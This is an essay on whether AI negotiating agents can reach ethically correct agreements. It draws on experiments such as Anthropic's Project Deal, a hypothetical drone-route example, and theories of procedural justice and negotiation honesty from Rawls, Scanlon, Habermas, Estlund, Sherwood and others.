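# Can negotiating agents reach an ethically correct decision?

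## What negotiating agents do, and what is being asked of them

In automated negotiation, computer programs called *negotiating agents* bargain with each other. Each agent acts for a person or an organisation, its *principal*, and can make, accept or refuse offers. Researchers have worked on such agents since the early 1980s, mostly for bargaining over prices, quantities and delivery dates. More recently, a few groups of engineers have proposed agents that also bargain over their principals' moral preferences, such as how much privacy to give up for better data or whose robot should take the lift first. People who ask whether an agreement between such agents can count as ethically correct often mean different things by the question, and the answer also depends partly on what the agents do when they negotiate.

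For a long time the question was mostly academic. In 2017, Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues judged in *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf* that agents could not yet even renew a mobile phone contract, although simple trading bots and programs that place last-second bids on eBay were already in use. According to PYMNTS's trade-press article *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (July 2026), agents now negotiate supplier contracts and close deals at scale, while companies are still working out how much authority to give them. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (September 2026), however, describes agents that complete purchases on their own as still impractical, because people do not trust them with binding prices. Cognizant, an IT services company, was presenting its own remedy for that distrust and was writing about shoppers,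 while PYMNTS was writing about purchasing departments, so the two accounts may be compatible.

Experiments with negotiating agents are more advanced than their ordinary use. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School has studied more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, including some over employment and rental contracts, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times. The article also reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has asked law firms how a lawyer presses a client's case while still respecting a fair outcome.

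### From preferences to offers

A negotiation starts from a list of *issues*, the points that an agreement has to settle. The agent needs to know how its principal values each possible combination of terms, and the usual record of this is a *utility function*, which gives every possible agreement a number. In the simplest version the principal scores the options on each issue from 0 to 1 and gives each issue a weight. The utility of an agreement *x* is then the weighted sum

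u(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

where vᵢ is the score on issue *i* and wᵢ its weight. A tenant who puts 0.7 on rent and 0.3 on the moving date will, on this formula, put up with a bad date if the rent is low enough. An *ethical profile* is a similar record for moral considerations: it holds how much weight a principal gives to privacy, say, or to protecting wildlife. The sum assumes that enough of one thing makes up for the loss of another. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, point out that existing negotiation techniques mostly rest on this assumption, and that moral values often have no common scale on which to make the exchange.

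Filling in the numbers is hard even for ordinary goods, for several reasons listed by Baarslag and colleagues. People tire of questions and find it difficult to put their preferences into words. They may also reverse a preference when someone describes the same outcome as a loss instead of a gain. Preferences can also change over weeks or months, so an agent may keep pursuing what its principal used to want.

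The *protocol* is the set of rules for exchanging offers. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) describes the two basic forms.

In the simpler protocol, as that paper describes it, one party makes a single offer and the other accepts or rejects it. In the *alternating-offers protocol*, the first agent makes an offer, and the second can accept it or make a counteroffer. They take turns until someone accepts, someone quits or time runs out. Agents usually concede a little each round. Under a common rule, an agent accepts an offer that is worth at least as much to its principal as the counteroffer the agent was about to make.

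Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes agents trading real goods from start to finish. In December 2025 a Claude model interviewed 69 of the company's employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they would sell, what they might buy and how they wanted to bargain. The answers went into written instructions for each person's agent, and the agents then traded in a chat channel without human approval. One employee wanted a bicycle, and his agent announced a budget of up to $100, which a negotiation textbook would not recommend. Another agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair for about $75. The buyer's agent proposed $55, the seller's agent countered with $65, and the buyer's agent accepted. The market produced 186 deals, worth just over $4,000. The agents had no fixed protocol and worked from instructions in plain English, so how well they understood their principals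 was something to measure afterwards.

### What the parties could have agreed on

To judge an agreement, one has to know the alternatives. Baarslag and colleagues give a small example in which two parties, here called Ann and Ben, have two matters to settle. The first has two possible outcomes and the second has three. Each pair in the table lists Ann's utility first, and the inner cells show what each package is worth if they settle both matters together.

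| | Second matter: (2, 3) | Second matter: (4, 2) | Second matter: (6, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First matter: (1, 6)** | (3, 9) | (5, 8) | (7, 7) |
| **First matter: (3, 2)** | (5, 5) | (7, 4) | (9, 3) |

The six packages are the set of possible agreements. The *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they reach none of them. If it is 2 for each, every package is better for both Ann and Ben than no agreement. If Ben could get 4 elsewhere, his agent should refuse (9, 3), and the range of acceptable deals shifts in his favour before anyone makes an offer.

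An agreement is *Pareto-efficient* if no available alternative is better for one party and at least as good for the other. The package (5, 5) is not efficient, because (7, 7) is better for both. Neither is (7, 4), because (7, 7) gives Ann the same and Ben more. The other four packages are efficient. Ann and Ben could easily end up with (5, 5) by settling one matter at a time, since no outcome in either negotiation looks wasteful by itself. Agents that can search through packages are useful in practice because they can help avoid such results.

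Efficiency does little to answer the moral question. Both (3, 9) and (9, 3) are efficient, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer either. Even (7, 7) may not be as fair as it looks, because each person's number is on a different scale and nothing so far guarantees that 7 means the same on both. Rules for picking one outcome from the set, which theorists call *bargaining solutions*, need further assumptions. A later section compares these rules.

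When the only issue is price, almost any price is efficient, because whatever the buyer saves, the seller loses. Anthropic ran its marketplace four times, and in one of the other runs the same employee sold the same broken bike to the same colleague for $38, with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acting for the seller. If both people preferred either price to no sale, $38 and $65 are equally efficient. Efficiency also depends only on the parties' utilities, whatever preferences those reflect. A landlord's utility function can include a reluctance to let to some ethnic group as well as a wish for a longer lease, and the interests of people outside the negotiation are not counted.

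### Interests, morals and the law

The two employees with the bike had a *conflict of interests*, since one wanted to pay less and the other to receive more. They could have held identical views on ethics. Baarslag and colleagues use the allocation of donated organs as an example of a *moral disagreement*. One principle gives priority to effort or merit, another treats everyone the same, and a third gives priority to need. Two doctors with nothing personal to gain may argue for different principles because each thinks the other's is wrong. The bike's buyer and seller could meet in the middle without either having made a mistake. The doctors may also have good reasons to compromise, but meeting halfway would not show that they had found the right way to allocate a liver.

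Agents that bargain over ethical profiles will often face conflicting interests and disagreements about values at the same time. Autili and colleagues use the example of a drone that monitors the environment. More frequent flights bring better data, but they disturb wildlife and intrude on the privacy of people living nearby. A conservation agency and a residents' group have different interests in where the drone flies, and they may also disagree about how much privacy matters compared with the survival of a species.

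Engineers use a distinction from the philosopher Luciano Floridi to limit what agents can negotiate. In Autili and colleagues' version, *hard ethics* covers the binding constraints that law, regulation and safety requirements impose, and *soft ethics* covers the moral choices that remain within them. The drone must follow airspace rules whatever its users prefer. How to balance data against privacy and disturbance is a question of soft ethics, and several answers may be defensible. Autili and colleagues want agents to negotiate questions of this second kind.

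Floridi's own distinction is slightly different. As *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (2024) describes it, soft ethics is "post-compliance ethics", concerned with what one ought to do after meeting the rules, while hard ethics is what may help to make or shape the law. Hard ethics in that sense can provide grounds for criticising a law. The engineers' version takes the law as given, so if the law is flawed, an agent can obey it and still help to bring about something seriously wrong.

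### Three questions in one

The question of whether agents reached the correct decision may mean whether they served their principals well. This report calls that *fidelity*, the match between an outcome and what the principals' stated preferences imply. Fidelity is not the same as getting the best price. One participant in Anthropic's market told the interviewer that he wanted colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", so an agent that squeezed an extra $10 out of a colleague would have served him badly.

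Researchers can at least try to measure fidelity. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees exchanged books through their agents and separately ranked ten books. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking agreed with its employee's on 61% of pairs of books. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for so short a conversation, though a random ranking would agree on about half. Most of the market's shortfall came from what the agents did not know about the employees, and comparatively little came from how the agents traded.

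Asking the principals whether they are content is a weaker test. In Project Deal, Haiku got people worse prices than the stronger model did, yet they rated the fairness of its deals almost identically, at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for the stronger model on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the two mixed runs, 11 preferred the results of the run in which Haiku represented them. Another participant's agent judged his taste correctly but missed that he already owned a snowboard identical to the one it bought him. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news report, describes a proposal by the Project Swap researchers to test whether an agent has understood its client, perhaps alongside a certificate like a broker's licence.

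Such a test would not address a second question, whether the outcome is morally right. Suppose that a research institute and a conservation agency share the drone. The institute asks for sharp images every morning, and the agency asks that the drone keep away from nesting sites. Their agents settle on a low route over a village, which is legal and gives both principals everything they asked for. The villagers are *third parties*: the agreement affects them, but no agent represents them in the negotiation. They now have a camera over their gardens every day, although a slightly longer route would have avoided this. The agents have been completely faithful to their principals, but the agreement is still wrong on almost any view of ethics, because it saves a trivial amount of battery by putting a serious burden on people who had no say. An agent that took the longer route because it misread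 its instructions would have treated the villagers better, even though it served its principal less faithfully. Autili and colleagues list the treatment of affected people who cannot or do not take part among the problems that engineers have yet to solve.

The remaining question is whether the agents made a moral decision at all. In Project Swap, half the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half also had to make sure everyone went home with a book. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, a French report on the experiment, reports that the second group accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. The experimenters had written this consideration for others into the agents' instructions. The same behavior would look considerate in a person, but it takes a further argument to show that following such instructions amounts to moral judgment.

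Cognizant's arbiter is fixed code that receives a buyer's private ceiling and a seller's private floor. If the ceiling is below the floor, it returns no agreement. Otherwise, it picks the midpoint, so a ceiling of $1,000 and a floor of $910 give a price of $955. That may well be a fair price for a trip to Santa Cruz, but few people would say the formula made a moral decision.

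## Choosing what "correct" means

Cognizant's arbiter set the price of a trip to Santa Cruz at $955, halfway between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would take. Calling that price correct could mean that a right price existed before the bargaining began and the formula produced it. It could also mean that no price was right beforehand, and $955 became right because the rule treated both sides alike. A judge would have to know the right price to check the first claim, and whether the rule was fair and the parties followed it to check the second.

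### Cakes, trials and bets

The political philosopher John Rawls sorted procedures along these lines in *A Theory of Justice* (1999). He starts with people who want to share a cake, where the fair division is equal. One of them cuts the cake and takes the last piece. He will cut it equally, because the others would leave him any smaller slice. Rawls calls this *perfect procedural justice* because there is an independent standard for the right outcome and a procedure that is sure to meet it.

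A criminal trial also has an independent standard, since it should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. But no rules of evidence can guarantee that result. A court can do everything properly and still convict an innocent person, so a trial is a case of *imperfect procedural justice*.

In *pure procedural justice*, there is no independent standard for a fair result. If people make a series of fair bets, the result is fair, or at least not unfair, however the money ends up. Rawls requires that the bets have an average gain of zero, that everyone bet voluntarily, that no one cheat, and that the background circumstances be fair. The betting must also take place. Almost any distribution of money could have come about through fair bets, so that possibility alone doesn't make a distribution fair. Therefore, if a program predicts the deal two people would have struck and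 imposes it on them, pure procedural justice doesn't make the deal fair, because they never negotiated it.

Which of these a negotiation resembles depends on what is at stake. If the right price is the one that splits the gain equally, the arbiter resembles the cake-cutter. With a buyer's ceiling of $1,000 and a seller's floor of $910, there is $90 to share, and each side gets $45. But the arbiter's formula produces an equal split only if both sides report their limits truthfully. A cutter who cheats ends up with the smallest slice, whereas a buyer who falsely reports a ceiling of $950 lowers the price from $955 to $930 and gains another $25.

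The sale of the broken bicycle in Anthropic's market is closer to the bets. Few people would say that $65 was its true price and $38 a mistake. But bets are fair only if the dice are fair, and the seller who got $38 had a weaker model bargaining for them. Rawls also applies pure procedural justice to a whole economic system with a just constitution and just institutions, which two honest traders can't supply by themselves. He thinks it is a mistake to demand that each transaction be just on its own.

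The agreement between the research institute and the conservation agency to fly their drone low over a village looks like a trial that reached the wrong verdict. The agents followed the protocol and stayed within the law, but the outcome was wrong because the villagers had a claim to some privacy before the negotiation began.

Many negotiations combine these features and fit what Rawls calls *quasi-pure procedural justice*. In his account, the principles of justice rule out some laws and leave a range of others that are equally just. A law within that range is just if a legislature has enacted it in the way a just constitution allows. Applied to negotiation, this means that some agreements are wrong however the parties reach them, and that fair bargaining can settle which of the rest to adopt. The engineers' division between hard and soft ethics is similar, except that the limits come from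 law and safety rules. The drone's route was legal, so it falls within the engineers' limits, but a judge who took the limits from justice would rule it out.

People disagree about where independent standards exist. Rawls points out that a utilitarian has one for every distribution, the greatest net balance of satisfaction. A utilitarian therefore has to treat even the bicycle sale as a kind of trial. To settle such disputes, we have to ask what could make a moral verdict true. Suppose a planner from another region, with nothing at stake, reads the drone agreement and calls it unjust. The institute and the agency reply that they both accepted it.

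### Agreement as evidence

According to *moral realism*, some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes or agrees to. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes two such theories in his 1982 essay *Contractualism and Utilitarianism*. W. D. Ross held that rightness is a property of its own, a sort of fittingness, which people can recognise but cannot explain in other terms. Philosophical utilitarianism, as Scanlon calls it, holds that the only fundamental moral facts are about how well individual lives go. On either theory, the planner may be right whether or not the parties agree.

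Agreement can still be evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose two advisers answer a yes-or-no moral question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both will be right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 49 cases out of 58, or about 84%. If the second adviser copies the first, the figure falls to 70%.

Negotiating agents are poor advisers in this sense. Claude models bargained on both sides of the deals in Anthropic's market, and two agents that run on similar models may well share blind spots. More importantly, when an agent concedes a little in each round because a deadline is approaching, its acceptance shows that the deal is good enough for its principal, not that the agent believes the deal is right. A realist can therefore treat the drone agreement as decent evidence that the low route suits the institute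 and the agency, but it is almost no evidence about what they owe the villagers.

The computer scientists Dennis and Fisher (2024) reach a similar view about machine ethics in general. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, they argue from an example that asking stakeholders for their values and using those is not enough to guarantee that a system is correct. Builders may want to do this because ethical dilemmas often have no agreed solution.

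But realism does not supply the missing standard. As Scanlon notes, a person could share Ross's view of what rightness is and be either a utilitarian or a believer in moral rights. A realist judge still has to choose between such theories and defend the choice to parties who may hold a different one.

### Agreements nobody has made

*Constructivism* holds that a principle is right because people would agree to it under suitable conditions, so which principles are right depends largely on those conditions. In Rawls's version, the parties choose principles for society's main institutions from behind a *veil of ignorance*, where none of them knows their own class, talents or idea of a good life. He argues that they would choose equal basic liberties and allow economic inequalities only if these benefited everyone, especially the worst off.

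Choosing principles behind Rawls's veil of ignorance has little in common with how agents negotiate. A negotiating agent starts out knowing what its principal wants and what the principal could get elsewhere, which is the information the veil removes. Without it, Rawls says, the parties have no basis for bargaining in the usual sense. Someone who threatened to hold out would not know which principles to hold out for. Since everyone reasons alike, one person picked at random could choose for all of them. Rawls wants this result because he says "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a principle of justice. The principles chosen this way then regulate all later agreements, including any deal between two agents.

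Rawls wants to build on pure procedural justice, which requires that the procedure actually be carried out, but nobody has ever stood behind the veil of ignorance. This seems puzzling. Rawls answers that anyone can take up the position at any time by reasoning without the excluded information. To say that people would choose a principle there means that reasoning under those restrictions leads to it. Someone judging the drone agreement would need to produce that reasoning, and the record of the agents' offers would not help them do so.

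Scanlon's test does not use a veil of ignorance. An act is wrong if, in the circumstances, it would be disallowed by any set of principles for general behaviour that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement". This version is from his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His 1982 essay uses "system of rules" instead of "set of principles".

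The qualifications matter for bargaining. Scanlon uses *informed* to exclude agreement based on false beliefs about what will happen, and *unforced* to exclude both coercion and cases where someone accepts poor terms because the other side can hold out longer. It would be unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

Scanlon asks what people could reject rather than what they could accept, because some people will put up with too much. Self-sacrificing people might reasonably accept a principle that imposes severe hardship on them for the general good. But if they could just as reasonably refuse it, the principle is in doubt. The participant in Anthropic's market who did not want to look like a haggler might have happily taken a poor price, and a software agent will take whatever its instructions allow. In both cases,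 acceptance does not show that there was no good reason to refuse.

To apply the test to the drone, we first have to state the principle behind the agreement, which is roughly that operators may film private gardens every day whenever that saves them a little battery. The villagers have a strong reason to object, and forbidding the practice would burden operators very little. The villagers could therefore reasonably reject the principle, so the planner is right even though both signatories were content.

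Privacy raises a complication, which Scanlon (2025) discusses in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*. People have reason to want privacy whatever the local customs are, but they need customs or rules to settle what counts as an intrusion. If a needed practice exists and is neither unfair nor too burdensome, breaking it is wrong even when the particular intrusion does no other harm. If the practice does not exist yet, part of the wrong lies in failing to help establish one. So the institute and the agency may have acted wrongly even if the village has no settled rule about drones.

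Scanlon now somewhat regrets having called his theory *contractualism*, because the name suggests that morality rests on an agreement, whether actual or hypothetical. He thinks it rests on the reasons people have for accepting or rejecting principles. A realist may reply that this is still realism, with facts about reasons in place of facts about rightness. That is partly right, though wrongness still depends on what people can justify to one another. Scanlon also allows that some questions about reasons have no definite answer, in which case some moral questions have none either. The drone case might be one of these if the longer route would lose the institute half its data. The test leaves this weighing to judgment, except in the formal versions of contractualism that a later section describes.

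Jürgen Habermas gives discussion a larger role. According to the *discourse principle* in his *Between Facts and Norms*, a norm of action is valid if and only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. Participants in such a discourse offer each other reasons, and are supposed to change their minds only when they hear a better argument. The book distinguishes this from bargaining. People who reach a consensus accept it for the same reasons, whereas the parties to a compromise may accept it for different reasons. Habermas therefore applies the principle to bargaining only indirectly, by asking whether the procedure gives all the affected interests a fair chance. The drone agreement was a compromise, and the procedure gave the villagers' interests no chance. Scanlon doubts that Habermas's theory is more fundamental than his own, because he thinks both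 ultimately rest on similar claims about reasons.

### Who can say no

*The Democracy/Contractualism Analogy* (Estlund, 2003) argues that a democratic procedure can't be counted on to reach the right decision just because it resembles an ideal one. In the ideal situation, everyone affected takes part, no one has more bargaining power than anyone else, and one reasonable objection is enough to defeat a proposal. Real democracies give no vote to children, foreigners or future generations, and power is unequal among those who do vote. A large state also couldn't sensibly give every citizen a veto, because someone would always use it to block a proposal to which there was no reasonable objection.

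Estlund uses a small example to show why the veto matters so much. Four people, w, x, y and z, consider four proposals. Each number is the weight of one person's objection to one proposal, on a scale up to 10.

| Person | Proposal A | Proposal B | Proposal C | Proposal D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x | 1 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| y | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| z | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

He supposes, for illustration, that the ideal parties press their own objections but make allowances for others. They will not veto a proposal if every alternative would leave someone with an objection at least as weighty as their own. Under this rule x blocks B, because no objection to any of the alternatives has a weight above 2. In an ordinary vote B can win by three to one, because w, y and z have no objection to it.

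Unlike a voter, each negotiating agent can refuse a deal, which gives its principal, but no one else, a veto. If x is not represented in the negotiation, B passes unanimously, which is roughly how the drone came to fly over the village. The rule allows proposals A, C and D but does not determine which to choose, so a fair negotiation could reasonably settle that.

Even between the parties, the real veto falls short of the ideal one, because a party that can manage comfortably without an agreement can get better terms by threatening to refuse. In the ideal situation nobody can use that threat, because bargaining power is equal and everyone wants some agreement.

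Estlund concludes that justice needs participants who think about justice and are prepared to take up reasonable objections that are not their own. The same seems true of agents. If each agent faithfully presses its principal's interests, no agent will raise the villagers' objection unless a principal cares about it or a designer has written it into the agents' instructions.

Estlund's own theory, in his 2008 book *Democratic Authority*, is that a democratic decision has authority because it comes from a procedure that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view and tends to get things right more often than chance. The decision can have this authority despite some mistakes, as a jury's verdict does. Estlund doesn't base authority on fairness alone, because flipping a coin would then be as good as voting. Nor does he base it on correctness alone, because that would put the people who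 know best in charge, and he denies that knowing better gives anyone the right to rule.

A planner who took this view could think a decision unjust and still think that people should abide by it. The villagers have no such obligation to abide by the agents' decision about the drone. The procedure had no tendency to reach the right decision about their privacy, since none of the negotiating agents objected to the low route. A planning board that heard the residents and had a decent record might be different. Estlund is also writing about laws, so it would take a further argument to show that a private bargain could bind anyone outside it.

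### Right for whom?

*Moral relativism* holds that an act is right or wrong only relative to the outlook of some person or community. Gilbert Harman defends a version of it in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975). He thinks that a group's morality rests on a tacit agreement its members reach by bargaining, and uses this to explain why people usually consider it worse to harm someone than to fail to help. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, but a strong duty to help would mostly benefit the poor and the weak, so the rich and the strong resist it. The resulting bargain is a strict rule against harm and a much weaker duty to help.

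On this relativist view, the planner and the parties can each reach a verdict that is correct relative to their own outlook. A negotiated decision can still be wrong, however. If the institute has a strict privacy code, the drone agreement is wrong by the institute's own standards. Or suppose that one doctor would allocate livers by need and another by merit, and that their agents agree to give each principle half the weight. The compromise may then be wrong by both doctors' standards.

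Deciding whose outlook to use is harder. The villagers live in the same country as the parties and probably share many of their moral views, so a relativist could judge the agreement by the outlook of the whole community. The agreement would very likely fail by that standard. But someone has to justify choosing that community, and relativism gives no guidance on which community to choose.

Scanlon's theory allows some local variation without going this far. There may be several acceptable ways to make binding promises or share the care of dependants, for example, and Scanlon thinks convention has to settle on one. Breaking the local convention is then wrong, even though a different one would have been fine. But if someone could reasonably reject a convention, the fact that it is the local one does not make breaking it wrong.

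### Software that works out its own ethics

Most people who build ethical machines choose the ethics first. *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Woodgate) takes principles from moral philosophy and implements them in agents. *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems* (Nallur and Collier, 2019) calls this approach *ethics by design* and proposes instead that agents develop a code of conduct by dealing with each other.

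Nallur and Collier start from the fact that machines by different makers already share roads, warehouses and markets. The designer of one machine cannot foresee all its encounters with the others. Each machine may behave well by its own rules while their combined effect is unacceptable, which makes it hard to hold any one of them responsible. People have also never settled on one set of ethics, and what they find acceptable changes over time. Nallur and Collier infer that it is better to concentrate on how ethics forms. They follow David Hume, who held that people learn what is right through the approval and disapproval they feel, and David Gauthier, who argued in *Morals by Agreement* that rational agents would agree to constrain themselves.

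Nallur and Collier propose a tournament in which agents with different strategies might play 100 rounds of one game and then 100 rounds of another. Each agent can simulate the consequences of its actions, recognise the others from game to game, and propose rules of behaviour that the others accept or reject. Agents keep to the rules they have agreed on, and codes that benefit the agents survive. Whatever code a majority still holds at the end counts as the ethics of that society of agents. Nallur and Collier describe this as work in progress and report no results.

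The theory of repeated games gives the idea some support. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that two players get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. In a single round, each does better by defecting. Now let them play indefinitely, with each round worth δ times the one before, and suppose that each cooperates until the other defects and never again afterwards. Cooperating for good is worth

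3/(1 − δ)

and defecting at once is worth

5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is in each player's interest as long as δ, the weight players give to future payoffs, is at least ½. Players who care that much about the future can keep a bargain without anyone to enforce it.

But the calculation includes only the players. If the players are two firms, and cooperating means keeping prices high, their cartel is stable by the same figures. Customers pay the higher prices but have no move in the game. The villagers are in the same position, since they cannot punish the drone's operators by cooperating less next time. Repeated games also have many stable outcomes, some very lopsided, so a code's survival is weak evidence that it is fair even to the agents who follow it. Nallur and Collier acknowledge that each agent's negotiating strength affects the results.

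Scanlon has a deeper objection to the tradition they draw on. He argues that in the theories of Gauthier and Gerald Gaus, other people's reasons count for me only if I happen to care about those people or am affected by what they are likely to do. Gaus requires that everyone have sufficient reason to prefer a rule to having no rule at all, so one person who thinks the needy undeserving can defeat a duty to help them. Gaus regards this as respect for each person's own standards, but Scanlon asks what respect it shows to the people who need the help. One could ask the same about a society of agents whose code depends on what benefits the agents.

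Hume's theory does not obviously support the tournament either. As Nallur and Collier summarise it, people become aware of good and evil when they consider an action from a sensitive and unbiased point of view. The tournament includes no such point of view, and an agent succeeds in it by getting good results for itself.

Nallur and Collier foresee that agents might settle on a code that is stable but "not palatable to human beings". They suggest a formal grammar to prevent such codes, but somebody must first specify which codes are unacceptable, which is again ethics by design. They conclude that design may be acceptable where ethicists agree and the interactions are well known, and that agreement among agents looks promising where many agents interact in many different ways.

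A smaller version of the proposal is easier to defend. When people need a convention and several would be acceptable to everyone affected, agents could choose one by agreement, and their agreement would make a moral difference. The order in which delivery robots pass through a narrow corridor might be an example. The agents would still need limits that were not set by their own negotiation.

### What a judge would have to show

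The planner and the parties can now see what each of them would have to establish, depending on the standard they choose.

| Standard | What a judge would have to show | The drone agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect procedural justice | What the right outcome is, and that the procedure always reaches it | Fails: nothing in the protocol protects the villagers |
| Imperfect procedural justice | What the right outcome is, and how reliably the procedure reaches it | A miss, like a wrongful conviction |
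| Pure procedural justice | That no independent standard applies, that the background was fair, and that the parties actually followed a fair procedure | Does not apply if the villagers had a prior claim to privacy |
| Quasi-pure procedural justice | That the outcome lies within the range justice allows, and that a fair procedure selected it | Outside the range |
| Moral realism | A defensible moral theory, and that the outcome fits it | Unjust on any theory that gives the villagers' privacy real weight |
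| Rawls's original position | Which principles people would choose behind the veil, and that the agreement respects them | Depends on the privacy rules that just institutions would set |
| Scanlon's test | That no one could reasonably reject the principles permitting the agreement | Fails: the villagers could |
| Habermas's discourse principle | That everyone affected could agree in rational discourse or, for a compromise, that the bargaining was fair to all the interests affected | Fails: the villagers' interests had no chance |
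| Estlund's theory of authority | That the procedure does better than chance, and that every reasonable point of view could accept it | No authority over the villagers |
| Moral relativism | Whose outlook counts, and that the agreement fits it | Depends on the outlook |
| Nallur and Collier's ethics by agreement | That a majority of agents keep to the code across many games | Could pass |

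## Checking the terms on which the parties bargained

Anyone who defends a negotiated outcome because the negotiation was fair has to say what made it fair, beyond the fact that the parties agreed. Luban (1985), in *Bargaining and Compromise*, describes two people, Rich and Poor, who will receive $1,000 if they can agree on how to divide it. Rich offers Poor $100 and threatens to walk away if Poor refuses. Rich can afford to lose the money and Poor can't, so Poor accepts.

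This negotiation succeeded if success means reaching an agreement. It may have left the two equally satisfied, since $100 could mean as much to Poor as $900 does to Rich. Luban still expects most people to find the result outrageous, partly because Rich got it by economic bullying. He complains that social scientists often count any agreement as a success. One textbook he discusses suggests that the best negotiators may be less committed to their own group's position, which seems to assume that refusing a deal could never be in the group's interest. A developer who scores negotiating agents by how many deals they close makes the same assumption.

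To judge the bargaining itself, one needs to know who had a representative, what the parties consented to, what each would have had without a deal, what they told each other and how they used any power they had.

### Sherwood's conditions

Sherwood's *The ethics of negotiation* (2023) offers an unusually definite account of fair bargaining. He wrote it as a doctoral thesis in philosophy after 30 years in private equity as a partner and negotiator at Permira, according to his LSE profile, *Dr Charles N.C. Sherwood*.

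Sherwood starts by observing that people negotiate where markets are imperfect. In such markets, a range of prices would leave both sides better off. For the trip to Santa Cruz, the range runs from $910 to $1,000, and the parties negotiate to settle on a price within it. Sherwood holds that no price in the range is the fair one beforehand, so the fairness of the agreement depends wholly on the fairness of the process. This makes negotiation a case of pure procedural justice, and he contrasts it with judgment and binding arbitration. On this view, a program that fixes the price itself, like Cognizant's arbiter, is not negotiating, and a defence of its prices would need other grounds.

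The fairness of the process depends in turn on three constraints. Negotiators must behave honestly, which includes not lying. They must seek outcomes that leave the other party no worse off than if the talks had failed. And they must not abuse extreme leverage, which Sherwood describes as a monopoly, cartel or single dominant buyer combined with essential goods and discriminatory pricing. Each is a *pro tanto* obligation, meaning that it holds unless something weightier overrides it. Sherwood claims that breaking any of these constraints makes the process unfair, and that keeping them all makes the outcome fair wherever in the range it falls.

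An example from John Locke shows what the leverage condition is for. In a note of 1695, quoted in *A Theory of Just Market Exchange* (Guzmán and Munger, 2019), Locke imagined a ship that had lost all its anchors and met another with an anchor to spare. The second ship is the only seller, the first cannot do without an anchor, and its distress tempts the seller to raise the price. Locke wrote that the seller should charge what she would charge a ship not in distress.

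Few negotiations come close to that. For example, the broken bicycle sold for only $38 when a weaker model bargained for the seller. If both people preferred a sale to no sale and the agents told the truth, that deal meets all of Sherwood's conditions. That is defensible, since nobody cancels a sale between two people because one of them haggled better. But an agent's skill depends on the model its principal pays for, and people can't usually buy the ability to haggle. Wealthier principals could get slightly better terms in every negotiation they enter, and Sherwood's conditions, as stated, don't prevent it.

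The process also probably doesn't settle everything, because nobody can tell whether a deal leaves someone worse off, or whether a price is discriminatory, without looking at the terms. Luban met a similar difficulty when considering a proposal by the legal scholar Murray Schwartz, who would call a negotiation unfair if it ends in an unconscionable result. Luban then tries defining a fair result as the average of what equally skilled negotiators would reach. But what they would reach depends on which tactics they may use, so the definitions of fair process and fair result depend on each other. Luban thinks this circle need not be vicious, because one can compare whole packages of answers about process and result. Sherwood's theory may be best understood similarly, as a case of what Rawls called quasi-pure procedural justice, in which a few outcomes are ruled out and the parties choose among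 the rest by bargaining honestly.

### Lies about the bottom line

The honesty condition would change ordinary bargaining more than the other conditions would. In *A Lie Is a Lie*, Sherwood describes a salesman, Zach, whose firm badly needs a buyer for its new packaging machine and would sell it for very little. No customer has enquired. Zach tells a buyer that others are very interested and that his boss will not permit discounts, and they settle on 20% off. Both claims are lies by Sherwood's definition, under which a person lies if he asserts something he believes to be false in order to deceive and disadvantage someone else.

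Many people would do the same. In a simulation that Sherwood cites, 96 business students played a vehicle manufacturer buying a part that they knew would be obsolete in three years. When the supplier asked directly how long the contract would last, 2% told the truth, 43% concealed it and 55% lied. American professional rules generally ban lawyers from making false statements, but they exempt statements about what settlement a client would accept.

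Luban is sceptical of what he calls the waiver theory, a common defence of bluffing which holds that negotiation is like poker and that everyone who takes part has agreed to be bluffed. A person who can't afford a trial may have had no real choice about negotiating, and so can hardly have waived anything. Besides, a lie works only on someone who doesn't recognise it, so negotiators must expect a good deal of honesty from each other. Sherwood adds that if everyone had agreed that claims about other customers might be false, there would be no point in making them.

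Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, thinks that people can consent to lies. The parlour game Liar, Liar requires players to deceive each other, so anyone who joins agrees to be deceived. A person can also agree to be told one falsehood in the next five minutes, and the lie can still succeed because she doesn't know which statement it is. However, Strudler sees no evidence that people in business consent in this way. Negotiating with someone who might lie is not consenting to the lie, just as accepting a lift from a man who sometimes drives drunk is not consenting to his driving drunk.

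He therefore defends a narrower class of lies on other grounds, those about the *reservation price*, the worst price a party would accept. He argues that people *assume the risk* of such lies when they knowingly and voluntarily expose themselves to it and it is fair to impose it on them. His example is a puritan who joins a poker game after announcing that nobody may lie to him. The puritan hasn't consented to any bluff, but he knew what he was joining, and it would be unfair to make the others change their game for him.

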